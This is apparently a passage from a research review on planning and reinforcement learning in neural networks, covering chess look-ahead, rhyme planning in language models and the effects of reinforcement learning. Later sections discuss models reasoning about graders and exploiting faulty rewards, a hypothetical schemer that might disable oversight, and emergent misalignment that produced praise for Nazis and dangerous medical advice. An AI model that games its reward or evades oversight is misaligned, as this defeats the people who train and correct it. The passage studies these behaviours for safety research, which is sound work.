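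One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing the weight for this one pair lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing all the other 4,095. Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece, such as a knight. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. These heads probably help compute what the piece will do after it reaches that square.

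A probe could also identify the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. The score can be this high only because the puzzles have a single best line and Leela solves them. The probe also received the first move's square. So the 92% measures how clearly Leela represents a forced continuation, not how often it looks ahead in ordinary games.

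The selection of puzzles affects the causal results too. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of play.

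### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes recovered the seventh move's square with low accuracy, but still did better than probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square.

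The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, especially when checkmate follows. Another head is more active in longer lines that do not end in checkmate. These differences complicate the idea of a general look-ahead routine. Leela's look-ahead seems to have specialised parts, as one would expect if training had strengthened whatever helped with common tactical patterns.

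Some parts do apply at several depths. Cruz found that the head responded to similar patterns of squares whether they involved moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. A network that had only memorised common combinations would be less likely to treat the same pattern alike at different distances. Still, Cruz says the study cannot determine whether Leela truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. A tactical pattern can include the moves that follow, so recognising it may be enough to activate them.

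The best evidence that Leela compares alternative moves comes from 609 puzzles in which it gave two different first moves a probability of about one half each. Cruz patched squares in one line of play and measured the effect on the other. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. So the expected continuation of a move can affect whether Leela chooses it over another, as it would in a search. But the comparison is between only two lines, in puzzles chosen for having two, while a conventional chess program examines thousands of positions.

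### When Leela finds a move and rejects it

A network may contain a planning mechanism and still not play the move the mechanism finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to read Leela's full move preferences after every layer. Applying filters like those of Jenner and colleagues gave 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output favoured another, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved.

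Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in these unsolved puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large influence, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, Leela gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%. Zeroing the attention weight from the third move's square to the first move's square reduced that probability to 1.0%. Leela also gave the rest of the winning line a high probability once the first move had been played for it.

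The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but Leela usually chose a quiet move, one that neither captured nor gave check. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer favoured features such as the safety of the player's own king or threats against the opponent. Early and middle layers favoured attack, and later layers increasingly favoured safety. The final feed-forward layer seemed especially important, because the network still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles just before it.

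They then pushed the activations at a late layer in a direction that made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions had much less effect.

The steering result supports the idea that a preference for safe play suppresses correct solutions, but does not isolate that cause. In the general set, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so there was no earlier solution to recover. Puzzles reward bold moves more often than ordinary games do, so a bolder network should score better on them for several reasons. Sandmann and colleagues also do not know how the network implements the preference.

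The late layers are useful overall. In a tournament between versions of Leela that chose moves using different layers, the version using the second-to-last layer earned a rating of 1,670, while the complete network earned 2,268. A mechanism that favours safe moves can therefore improve the average score in training and persist even though it spoils some winning combinations. Look-ahead and this mechanism can push the output towards different moves, so knowing that a network contains a planner is not enough to predict which move it will play.

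### The effect of learning from a search

Leela learned from games played by the full engine, which combined an earlier network with a search program. It was trained to reproduce how often the search had examined each possible first move. A network that can anticipate the results of a search will do well at this, so Leela is weaker evidence about what training produces when the target doesn't come from a search.

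However, the target recorded only how much of the search went to each first move, not which later moves had justified it. Leela had to develop its own representations of those later moves within the fixed number of layers of a single pass. This answers the objection that such a network has no room for look-ahead, at least for a few moves in forcing positions.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training target could explain the forgotten puzzles. They ran the original search on each puzzle, and it examined the correct move most often in 99.4% of them. On average, the target would have put 93.1% of its weight on that move. These positions probably never occurred in training, so the most likely explanation is that Leela applied a preference learned in ordinary positions to unusual ones.

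### Words chosen to suit a later word

Language models usually learn from text without a search program, and they produce each token in a single pass through the network. Hanna and Ameisen based their test on an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised by writing most of the line and then choosing a rhyme that fitted.

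Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before Claude wrote the word. When they intervened on the representations of planned rhymes, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed. The result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because the representations affect the planned word and the context that prepares for it. The planning also extends over most of a line. But Claude is a closed model, so researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment.

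Hanna and Ameisen therefore studied Qwen-3, a family of open models. They used shorter tasks in which one small word has to agree with a later one. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Every model they tested correctly produced "a" in over 80% of the cases that required it. This shows little, because "a" is much more common in English and a model can usually get it right by habit. The cases that required "an" were more informative:

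| Model size (parameters) | Performance when the answer is "an" | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always chose "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Improved with size, but unreliable | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14 billion | Correct in over 80% of cases | Many active in both successes and failures |

Inability to predict the later word does not fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a similar task about how many dogs were left, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute that the answer was 1, but they did not use it when choosing the verb and wrote "there are 1 dog".

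Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen traced how the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an". A feature for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made the model worse at choosing "an". When models had failed, making these features five times as strong greatly improved their performance, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Strengthening random features did not help. When the answer was "a", neither switching off nor strengthening the planned word's features had much effect, which suggests that the models plan mainly when their usual choice would be wrong.

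One objection is that "accountant" might promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers strengthened the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, so the intermediate features must matter. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This objection is harder to defend for "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number do not form a natural unit. The experiments were less successful on a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

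The features for planned words do not appear to be specific to planning. The feature for "accountant", for example, seems to represent accountants wherever they come up. To choose "an" in this way, the model only has to activate a likely later word early enough for other mechanisms to use it. It does not need a general planning routine or to compare several possible sentences.

Ordinary pretraining can reward this kind of planning without any foresight of its own, because anticipating a later word can lower the loss on the current token. If the text continues with "an accountant", a model that anticipates "accountant" assigns a higher probability to "an", so its loss at "an" falls.

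### Planning over a whole line

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets written by the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger models completed the rhyme more than half the time. The researchers found features in these models that tracked when a line was about to end and which sound it had to rhyme with. Models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead, and the researchers did not find that the rhyme shaped the rest of the line as it had in Claude.

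A model can therefore write acceptable couplets mostly by improvising. It can keep track of the required sound, write a plausible line, and pick a fitting word when the line is nearly over. Someone who saw only the finished couplets could easily mistake this for planning. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its training differed from Qwen's, so we can't tell whether size alone explains the difference between the two results.

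In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards particular words as the models wrote prose. The models showed some planning in both senses, producing the chosen word and adjusting the text before it. Both abilities increased with model size, but producing the word improved faster than preparing for it. Because Hanna and Ameisen supplied the planned word, the experiment shows that the models can use a plan, but not how often they form one unaided.

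The largest model whose features they examined has 14 billion parameters, so much larger ones may plan further ahead. Pretraining rewards this to some extent, because people who write couplets often choose a rhyme first and shape the line around it, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict the words before it slightly better. The gain at each word is probably small compared with the gain from learning grammar and common phrases, which might be why planning over a whole line appears later than choosing "an", if it appears at all.

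## What reinforcement learning strengthens in a pretrained language model

The Sokoban network started from random weights, so everything it could do had to develop during reinforcement learning. A pretrained language model can already write programs, solve some mathematical problems and imitate many kinds of author before reinforcement learning begins. The policy gradient directly strengthens only behaviour that the model samples, so reinforcement learning should make some of these existing behaviours more common before it produces any new ones.

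Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program does not check the reasoning, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model reached it by sound reasoning, a lucky guess or memorisation.

### One format displaces the others

Companies rarely publish their full pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning added. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models on mathematical text and collections of worked problems. Each collection had a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in two different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary prose.

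After pretraining on all three, a model with 150 million parameters answered in a mixture of formats. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Within one pass through the questions, it was writing almost only TinyGSM-style code, and its accuracy rose most over the same period.

In most runs, the format that had been most accurate at the start became dominant, even if another had been more common. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but still converged on TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model began with a similar mixture, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy fell. So a format's initial share and accuracy do not fully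 determine whether it becomes dominant. The formats may also differ in how quickly they improve, or share parameters in ways that help one more than another.

Model size mattered too. A model with a billion parameters, pretrained on the same three collections, converged on prose and ended up more accurate than the smaller one. Larger models can probably do more of the calculation without code.

Training also changed details that did not affect the reward. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM came to use one style of quotation mark around the comment at the top of each program, although either style would have run equally well. The example of A, B and C showed that the policy gradient tends to increase the ratio between two equally rewarded behaviours, and this may be a real case of that effect.

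Models fine-tuned only on GSM8K also did better on harder mathematics problems, so some of their gains went beyond style and carried over to new tasks.

### Success in one attempt and in many

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more common, the original model should find the same solutions given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

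Suppose there are only two problems, and training makes a model much better at one but stops it from ever solving the other:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it gets one attempt and far worse if it gets 256.

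Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

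With so many attempts, a model could reach some right answers by guessing. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The base model produced at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming problems provide a further check, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

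They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. On average, per token, these answers were about as probable as the ones the base model was most likely to write. But this comparison used only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model, and an average over tokens can hide a few improbable steps on which a solution depends. The pass@k results are therefore better evidence that the solutions were already in the base model.

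Distillation, which is supervised training on a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is to be expected, because supervised learning does not need the model to find the answer first.

### Replies from longer and narrower training

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that training added nothing, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that ordinary training makes such losses likely. Developers often sample eight answers to each problem. If one is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can barely improve its pass@256, but it can keep concentrating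 the model's answers on a few solutions and so harm performance on other problems.

A single success is weaker evidence than the argument assumes. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has about a 4% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, yet its chance of doing so in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only 72%. The argument holds for problems that the model solves more often.

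Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, for 20 passes through a standard problem set. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

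The researchers got stronger evidence by training the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. Its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. There were no correct answers to reinforce, so the updates could only make the wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for answers the model had not yet tried. Training can therefore help a model find a solution that was never rewarded.

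Another reply is that the effect of training may depend on its length. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first exploits solutions the model already finds, which can narrow its range, and that prolonged training then encourages exploration and widens it. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tests for such widening by giving trained models problems that base models fail and counting how many they solve within 1,024 attempts. Models trained with current reinforcement-learning methods solved only a modest share. Models distilled from a stronger teacher solved many more, but the training setups differed too much for a direct comparison.

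Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and a model takes each one correctly 20% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in ten million attempts, so no practical test would find it. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will complete the solution 35% of the time. Training would only have strengthened steps that were already common, but the model could now solve a problem that was previously out of reach in practice.

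For a single skill or a familiar format, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning amplifies what the pretrained model can already do. It is less clear how much a model can gain from amplifying familiar steps. Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce the new reasoning abilities they did not find.

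### Habits that training can build on

Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

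Before reinforcement learning, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check its results, backtrack when an approach failed, set subgoals, and work backwards from the target. To test whether these habits explained the gap, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them and then repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched Qwen.

Several controls narrowed down the cause:

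- Llama gained almost nothing from examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real reasoning, so extra length was not enough.
- It gained just as much from examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers, so correct solutions were not what it needed.
- It also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on ordinary mathematical text selected for the habits and rewritten as questions, reasoning and answers. Similar text without the habits brought little improvement.

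When Llama began with all four habits, training strengthened backtracking and checking, while setting subgoals and working backwards faded. But each of the fading habits survived when Llama had learned it alongside backtracking alone. Whether a habit grows therefore depends partly on which other habits the model has, much as a mechanism's immediate gain depends on how much error other mechanisms have already removed.

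Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits cause improvement. Their interventions support this for the game Countdown, the only task on which they studied reinforcement learning. Trying combinations and rejecting failures is an obvious way to win at Countdown, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

These habits amount to a written search, in which the model proposes a candidate, works out its result and compares that with the target. Reinforcement learning made such search more common when pretraining or fine-tuning had already supplied it, but did little to create it in Llama. Late in training, Qwen often stopped writing whether a result was too high or too low and just tried combinations until one worked, so a reader could still see the search but not the evaluation of each candidate.

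### When random rewards help

A behaviour can also spread during reinforcement learning without earning more reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1, and rewarding the right format regardless of the answer by 13.8.

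In the two-behaviour example, a random reward would make D zero, so training would favour neither behaviour on average. Unlike the example, GRPO, the algorithm that Shao and colleagues used, clips each update, so that a token gets no further push once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion. With a 20% limit, a token that starts at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but a token that starts at 90% never reaches it, because the limit would be 108%. *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to do. For Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of computer code.

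Rival explanations are based on Qwen's memorisation of benchmark problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore proposes that uninformative rewards shift the model from reasoning towards retrieving memorised answers.

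*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping is probably too weak to act as a signal, and that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* also reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family. Qwen's memory cannot explain these gains, which *Exploration vs Exploitation* attributes to the strength of the model. In Shao's experiments, however, Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so the cause is still unsettled.

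The response to random rewards also depends on how far a model's earlier training has gone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared checkpoints from different points in that training. The earliest barely improved even with true rewards, and later ones improved with true rewards but not much with random ones. For checkpoints from mid-training, a stage that follows the main part of pretraining, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. One interpretation is that these models could already do the task, but not reliably, and that further training made them more reliable even when the rewards were uninformative.

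If any of these accounts is right, researchers need to compare against a training run with random rewards, preferably on problems newer than the model, to tell whether the reward favoured a behaviour.

### Reasoning about the reward

Pretraining also teaches a model about tests, graders and reward functions, so it can enter reinforcement learning already in the habit of reasoning about how its answer will be scored. This reward-seeking differs from repeating what earned reward. A model may learn to write programs that pass tests without considering the tests, or it may work out what the tests check and write whatever will satisfy them.

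*Physics of RL* reports that this kind of reasoning emerged naturally in practice, and cites examples in an appendix to the anti-scheming paper that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published with OpenAI in September 2025. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that had carried out an attack during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how its scorer worked. These examples show that models sometimes reason about scoring, but not how often training favours such reasoning or whether it reflects a lasting aim. *Physics of RL* raises the question of whether the cases it cites arose from peculiarities of one training setup or from something more general, and offers a toy model of when reinforcement learning should favour this reasoning.

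In the toy model, every attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking reasoning or does not. Let p be the probability that it does, a the average reward when it does, and b the average reward when it does not. The toy model calls b the local skill, because it consists of habits suited to one training environment. The expected reward is

R = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

As in the two-behaviour example, each of the three quantities is the sigmoid of an underlying number, or latent, and training moves each latent along the gradient of R. A small rise in p changes R by a − b times as much, a rise in a changes it by p times as much, and a rise in b by 1 − p times as much. Multiplying each factor by the slope of the sigmoid gives the three rates. Suppose that reward-seeking is rare but initially works better, with p = 0.01, a = 0.6 and b = 0.3:

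| What changes | Rate of its latent | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to reason about reward, p | p(1 − p)(a − b) | 0.0030 |
| Skill when doing so, a | p·a(1 − a) | 0.0024 |
| Local skill, b | (1 − p)·b(1 − b) | 0.208 |

The local skill's latent changes about 70 times as fast as the tendency to reason about reward, because 99% of attempts train it. After about five units of time, the local skill has also reached 0.6, while p has risen only from 1% to 1.01%. From then on, reward-seeking has no advantage, and training starts to make it rarer.

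### Why more environments could reverse the result

A habit of asking what the grader wants could be useful in many environments, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle may help nowhere else. Suppose the model trains on N environments with the same starting values, and that two latents, reward-seeking and the skill of doing it well, transfer fully between them while local skills do not transfer at all. Every environment then strengthens those two latents, so they grow N times as fast as they would with one environment.

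With 70 environments, the tendency to reason about reward initially grows as fast as the local skills. With 30, it stays below 2% because the local skills catch up too soon. With 100, it passes 50% before the local skills reach 0.5, and then keeps growing because the model has few attempts left in which to practise anything else. If only a tenth of each environment's push carried over to the others, the starting rates would be equal at about 690 environments.

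*Physics of RL* describes simulations in which reward-seeking needs more environments to win when its initial probability is lower. The relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The same pattern appeared when environments differed and transfer between them weakened with distance. These simulations assume that reward-seeking is more effective on average than local skills and transfers at least as well. If either assumption is false, more varied training need not favour reward-seeking.

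The toy model simplifies training in other ways:

- The model can reach a perfect score with or without reward-seeking.
- Getting better at a task directly does nothing to improve performance when the model reasons about reward.
- Transfer from different environments simply adds up.
- Training uses all environments at once.

*Physics of RL* calls the second of these probably quite unrealistic. A model that has worked out what a grader rewards still has to do the task, so most of its local skill should remain useful. Allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to learn by shrinking its disadvantage in practice.

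The toy model also omits factors that could weaken the case for reward-seeking. One commenter pointed out that it assigns no penalty to reasoning about reward. If that reasoning helps only by drawing on local skills, training those skills directly might work better. Another commenter suggested that context-specific drives could make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. Transferring well between tasks also doesn't by itself distinguish reward-seeking from useful general abilities such as arithmetic.

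*Physics of RL* does not test these predictions and says that more mathematical work on the toy model is probably not worthwhile until someone does. It proposes small experiments in which researchers control the relevant quantities. They could fine-tune a language model so that reasoning about the grader gives it an advantage in certain environments, raise the starting frequency of that reasoning, and train on each environment alone and then on several together. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should need a smaller head start when training covers more environments.

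### Honest work and exploits

A model can also exploit a faulty grader without reasoning about it, which raises the question of when training favours the exploit. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a hypothetical agent whose honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and whose exploit always earns the reward. The agent starts out attempting honest work 10% of the time, using the exploit 1% of the time and failing otherwise, so its average reward is 0.09. The policy gradient raises the score for honest work at a rate of 0.071, almost eight times the rate of 0.0091 for the exploit, even though the exploit earns more reward per attempt.

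This advantage does not last. Once the agent works honestly in nearly every attempt, its average reward is close to 0.8, and only the exploit does better than average. Further training then makes the exploit more common until it dominates. An early checkpoint may therefore look safe even though the reward function favours cheating in the long run.

With small batches, chance also matters, because an agent that happens to use the exploit a few times early on may learn it much sooner. *Checking the Checkers* notes that models too weak to discover an error in their grader cannot learn to exploit it. Some stronger models also fail to exploit such errors. The review mentions that Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting faulty rewards even after researchers primed it to, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

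### Three motives behind the same behaviour

When training does produce an agent that exploits its grader, the behaviour alone does not reveal why. In a later clarification of the behavioral selection model, Mallen distinguishes three kinds of motivation that would all lead to the behaviour that training selects most strongly:

| Profile | What it aims for | Why training would select it |
|---|---|---|
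| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or continued influence over the system's behaviour, for its own sake | It does whatever leads to selection |
| Schemer | Long-term power, which it can use for almost any goal | It seeks selection as a means to that power |
| Kludge | A collection of narrower things that went with reward in training, such as passing particular tests or flattering the user | Its aims fit the training tasks |

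A kludge is a model with a patchwork of motives, while a fitness-seeker or schemer would organise its behaviour around one aim. In training, all three might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. After release, a schemer might try to disable oversight, and a capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to obtain reward. Mallen thinks a kludge is unlikely to pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently, because its aims fit the situations it was trained in.

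Motives that produce identical actions earn the same reward. In another of Geodesic's toy models, two ways of thinking lead to equally good results in training, so the initially more common one takes over, and the training curves look the same whichever one that is. If this carries over to language models, the outcome would depend on which motives pretraining and fine-tuning made more likely before reinforcement learning. So far, the evidence comes from artificial cases such as the model with Alice and Bob.

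Mallen concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection. A system that can deliberate about its aims might revise them, and systems that share memories or communicate might influence one another's aims, as people do through culture. Such changes could continue after training ends. Mallen thinks reflection might even be the main source of AI motivations, in which case knowing what training rewarded would not be enough to predict them.

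## What behaviour outside the training conditions shows

Different motives, such as Mallen's three profiles, can produce the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. So can different mechanisms, which lets researchers tell some of them apart by changing the conditions. In a patchwork of heuristics, some rules should still work while others apply in the wrong places, and the mistakes need not serve a common aim. A coherent planner should stay competent and pursue one aim throughout, even if it is the wrong one.

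These predictions overlap because, as the opening maze example showed, we cannot tell from an agent's aim whether it plans. It helps to check separately whether the agent keeps the same aim and whether it adapts its method.

### Capable agents with the wrong target

The early tests, from 2021 to 2023, used small networks that learned video games from scratch. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what the reward specified.

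Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. This fits the view of gradient descent as selection, because once the coin's position varies, running to the right leads to errors that a coin-seeking mechanism can remove. Reliance on location was harder to remove in the cheese maze. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within a region in the top right corner, agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

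Two further results suggest that the agents had learned something less unified than a goal. One comes from the critic, a part of the CoinRun agent that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall that ends the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. Because the critic does not choose actions, this mismatch does not show that the acting part had several aims.

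The other result comes from a maze in which the agent earns a reward for opening chests and uses up a key each time. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that show the keys it already holds. A planner with the mistaken goal of collecting keys might collect too many. Chasing the pictures looks more like the result of a rule that responds to anything resembling a key, although a planner that misread the screen could make the same mistake.

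In a third maze, the agent had learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. A preference like this is informative only if the agent can still solve the maze, so *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured both capability and preference in 100 agents trained from different random starts on a simplified version of the task.

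Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for telling a wrong goal from a loss of ability. It compares the probability of the agent's path under two hypotheses: that the agent is trying to maximise some reward, and that it follows an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a path to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. It gave about 7% to a path on which the agent got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point.

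But the test measures only behaviour, and a simple rule can produce the same path as a plan. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The planning account predicts competent pursuit of the wrong target, but in these games heuristics such as "move right" explain most of that behaviour equally well.

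### Several pulls in one maze network

Mini and colleagues had access to the internals of one of Langosco's maze networks, which was trained with the cheese always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the corner, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy.

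The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helps to separate the two readings. If the agent plans routes, its choice should depend on how many steps away the cheese is. But the straight-line distance predicted the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. The agent tended to head for cheese that was close on the screen, even though walls could make the route to it long, as one would expect from a visual heuristic.

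The researchers could also adjust the two pulls separately. They recorded how activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change as the agent ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese. In the same way, they found a change that strengthened the pull of the corner. Applying both edits at once produced both effects. However, adding the cheese change did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner change did not make it avoid the corner.

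In another experiment, setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often made the agent walk towards the corresponding place in the maze. The agent was easiest to redirect to places near its usual route to the top right.

These results fit several drives that depend on context, as in shard theory, better than one fixed target. But the network could instead have a single score that weighs closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner, which would also make its choices vary with distance. The experiments do not rule this out. The three distances also left almost a fifth of the agent's choices unexplained, and in some mazes the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

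### Training on insecure code

In language models, a small change in training can alter behaviour far outside the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards, the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that include praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the affected models scored only 47.4%. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

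Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in their tests. Training on insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which also depended on whether the request gave a legitimate reason for the insecure code.

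If the models had learned a patchwork of separate rules for separate topics, the damage would have stayed within programming, so the result is evidence against that version of the patchwork account. It isn't evidence of planning, because the models answered one question at a time and none of these tests required them to pursue an aim over several steps.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it by using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so they infer that the broad behaviour was easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represented it. Characters such as a "bad boy persona" appeared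 in some of the trained models' reasoning.

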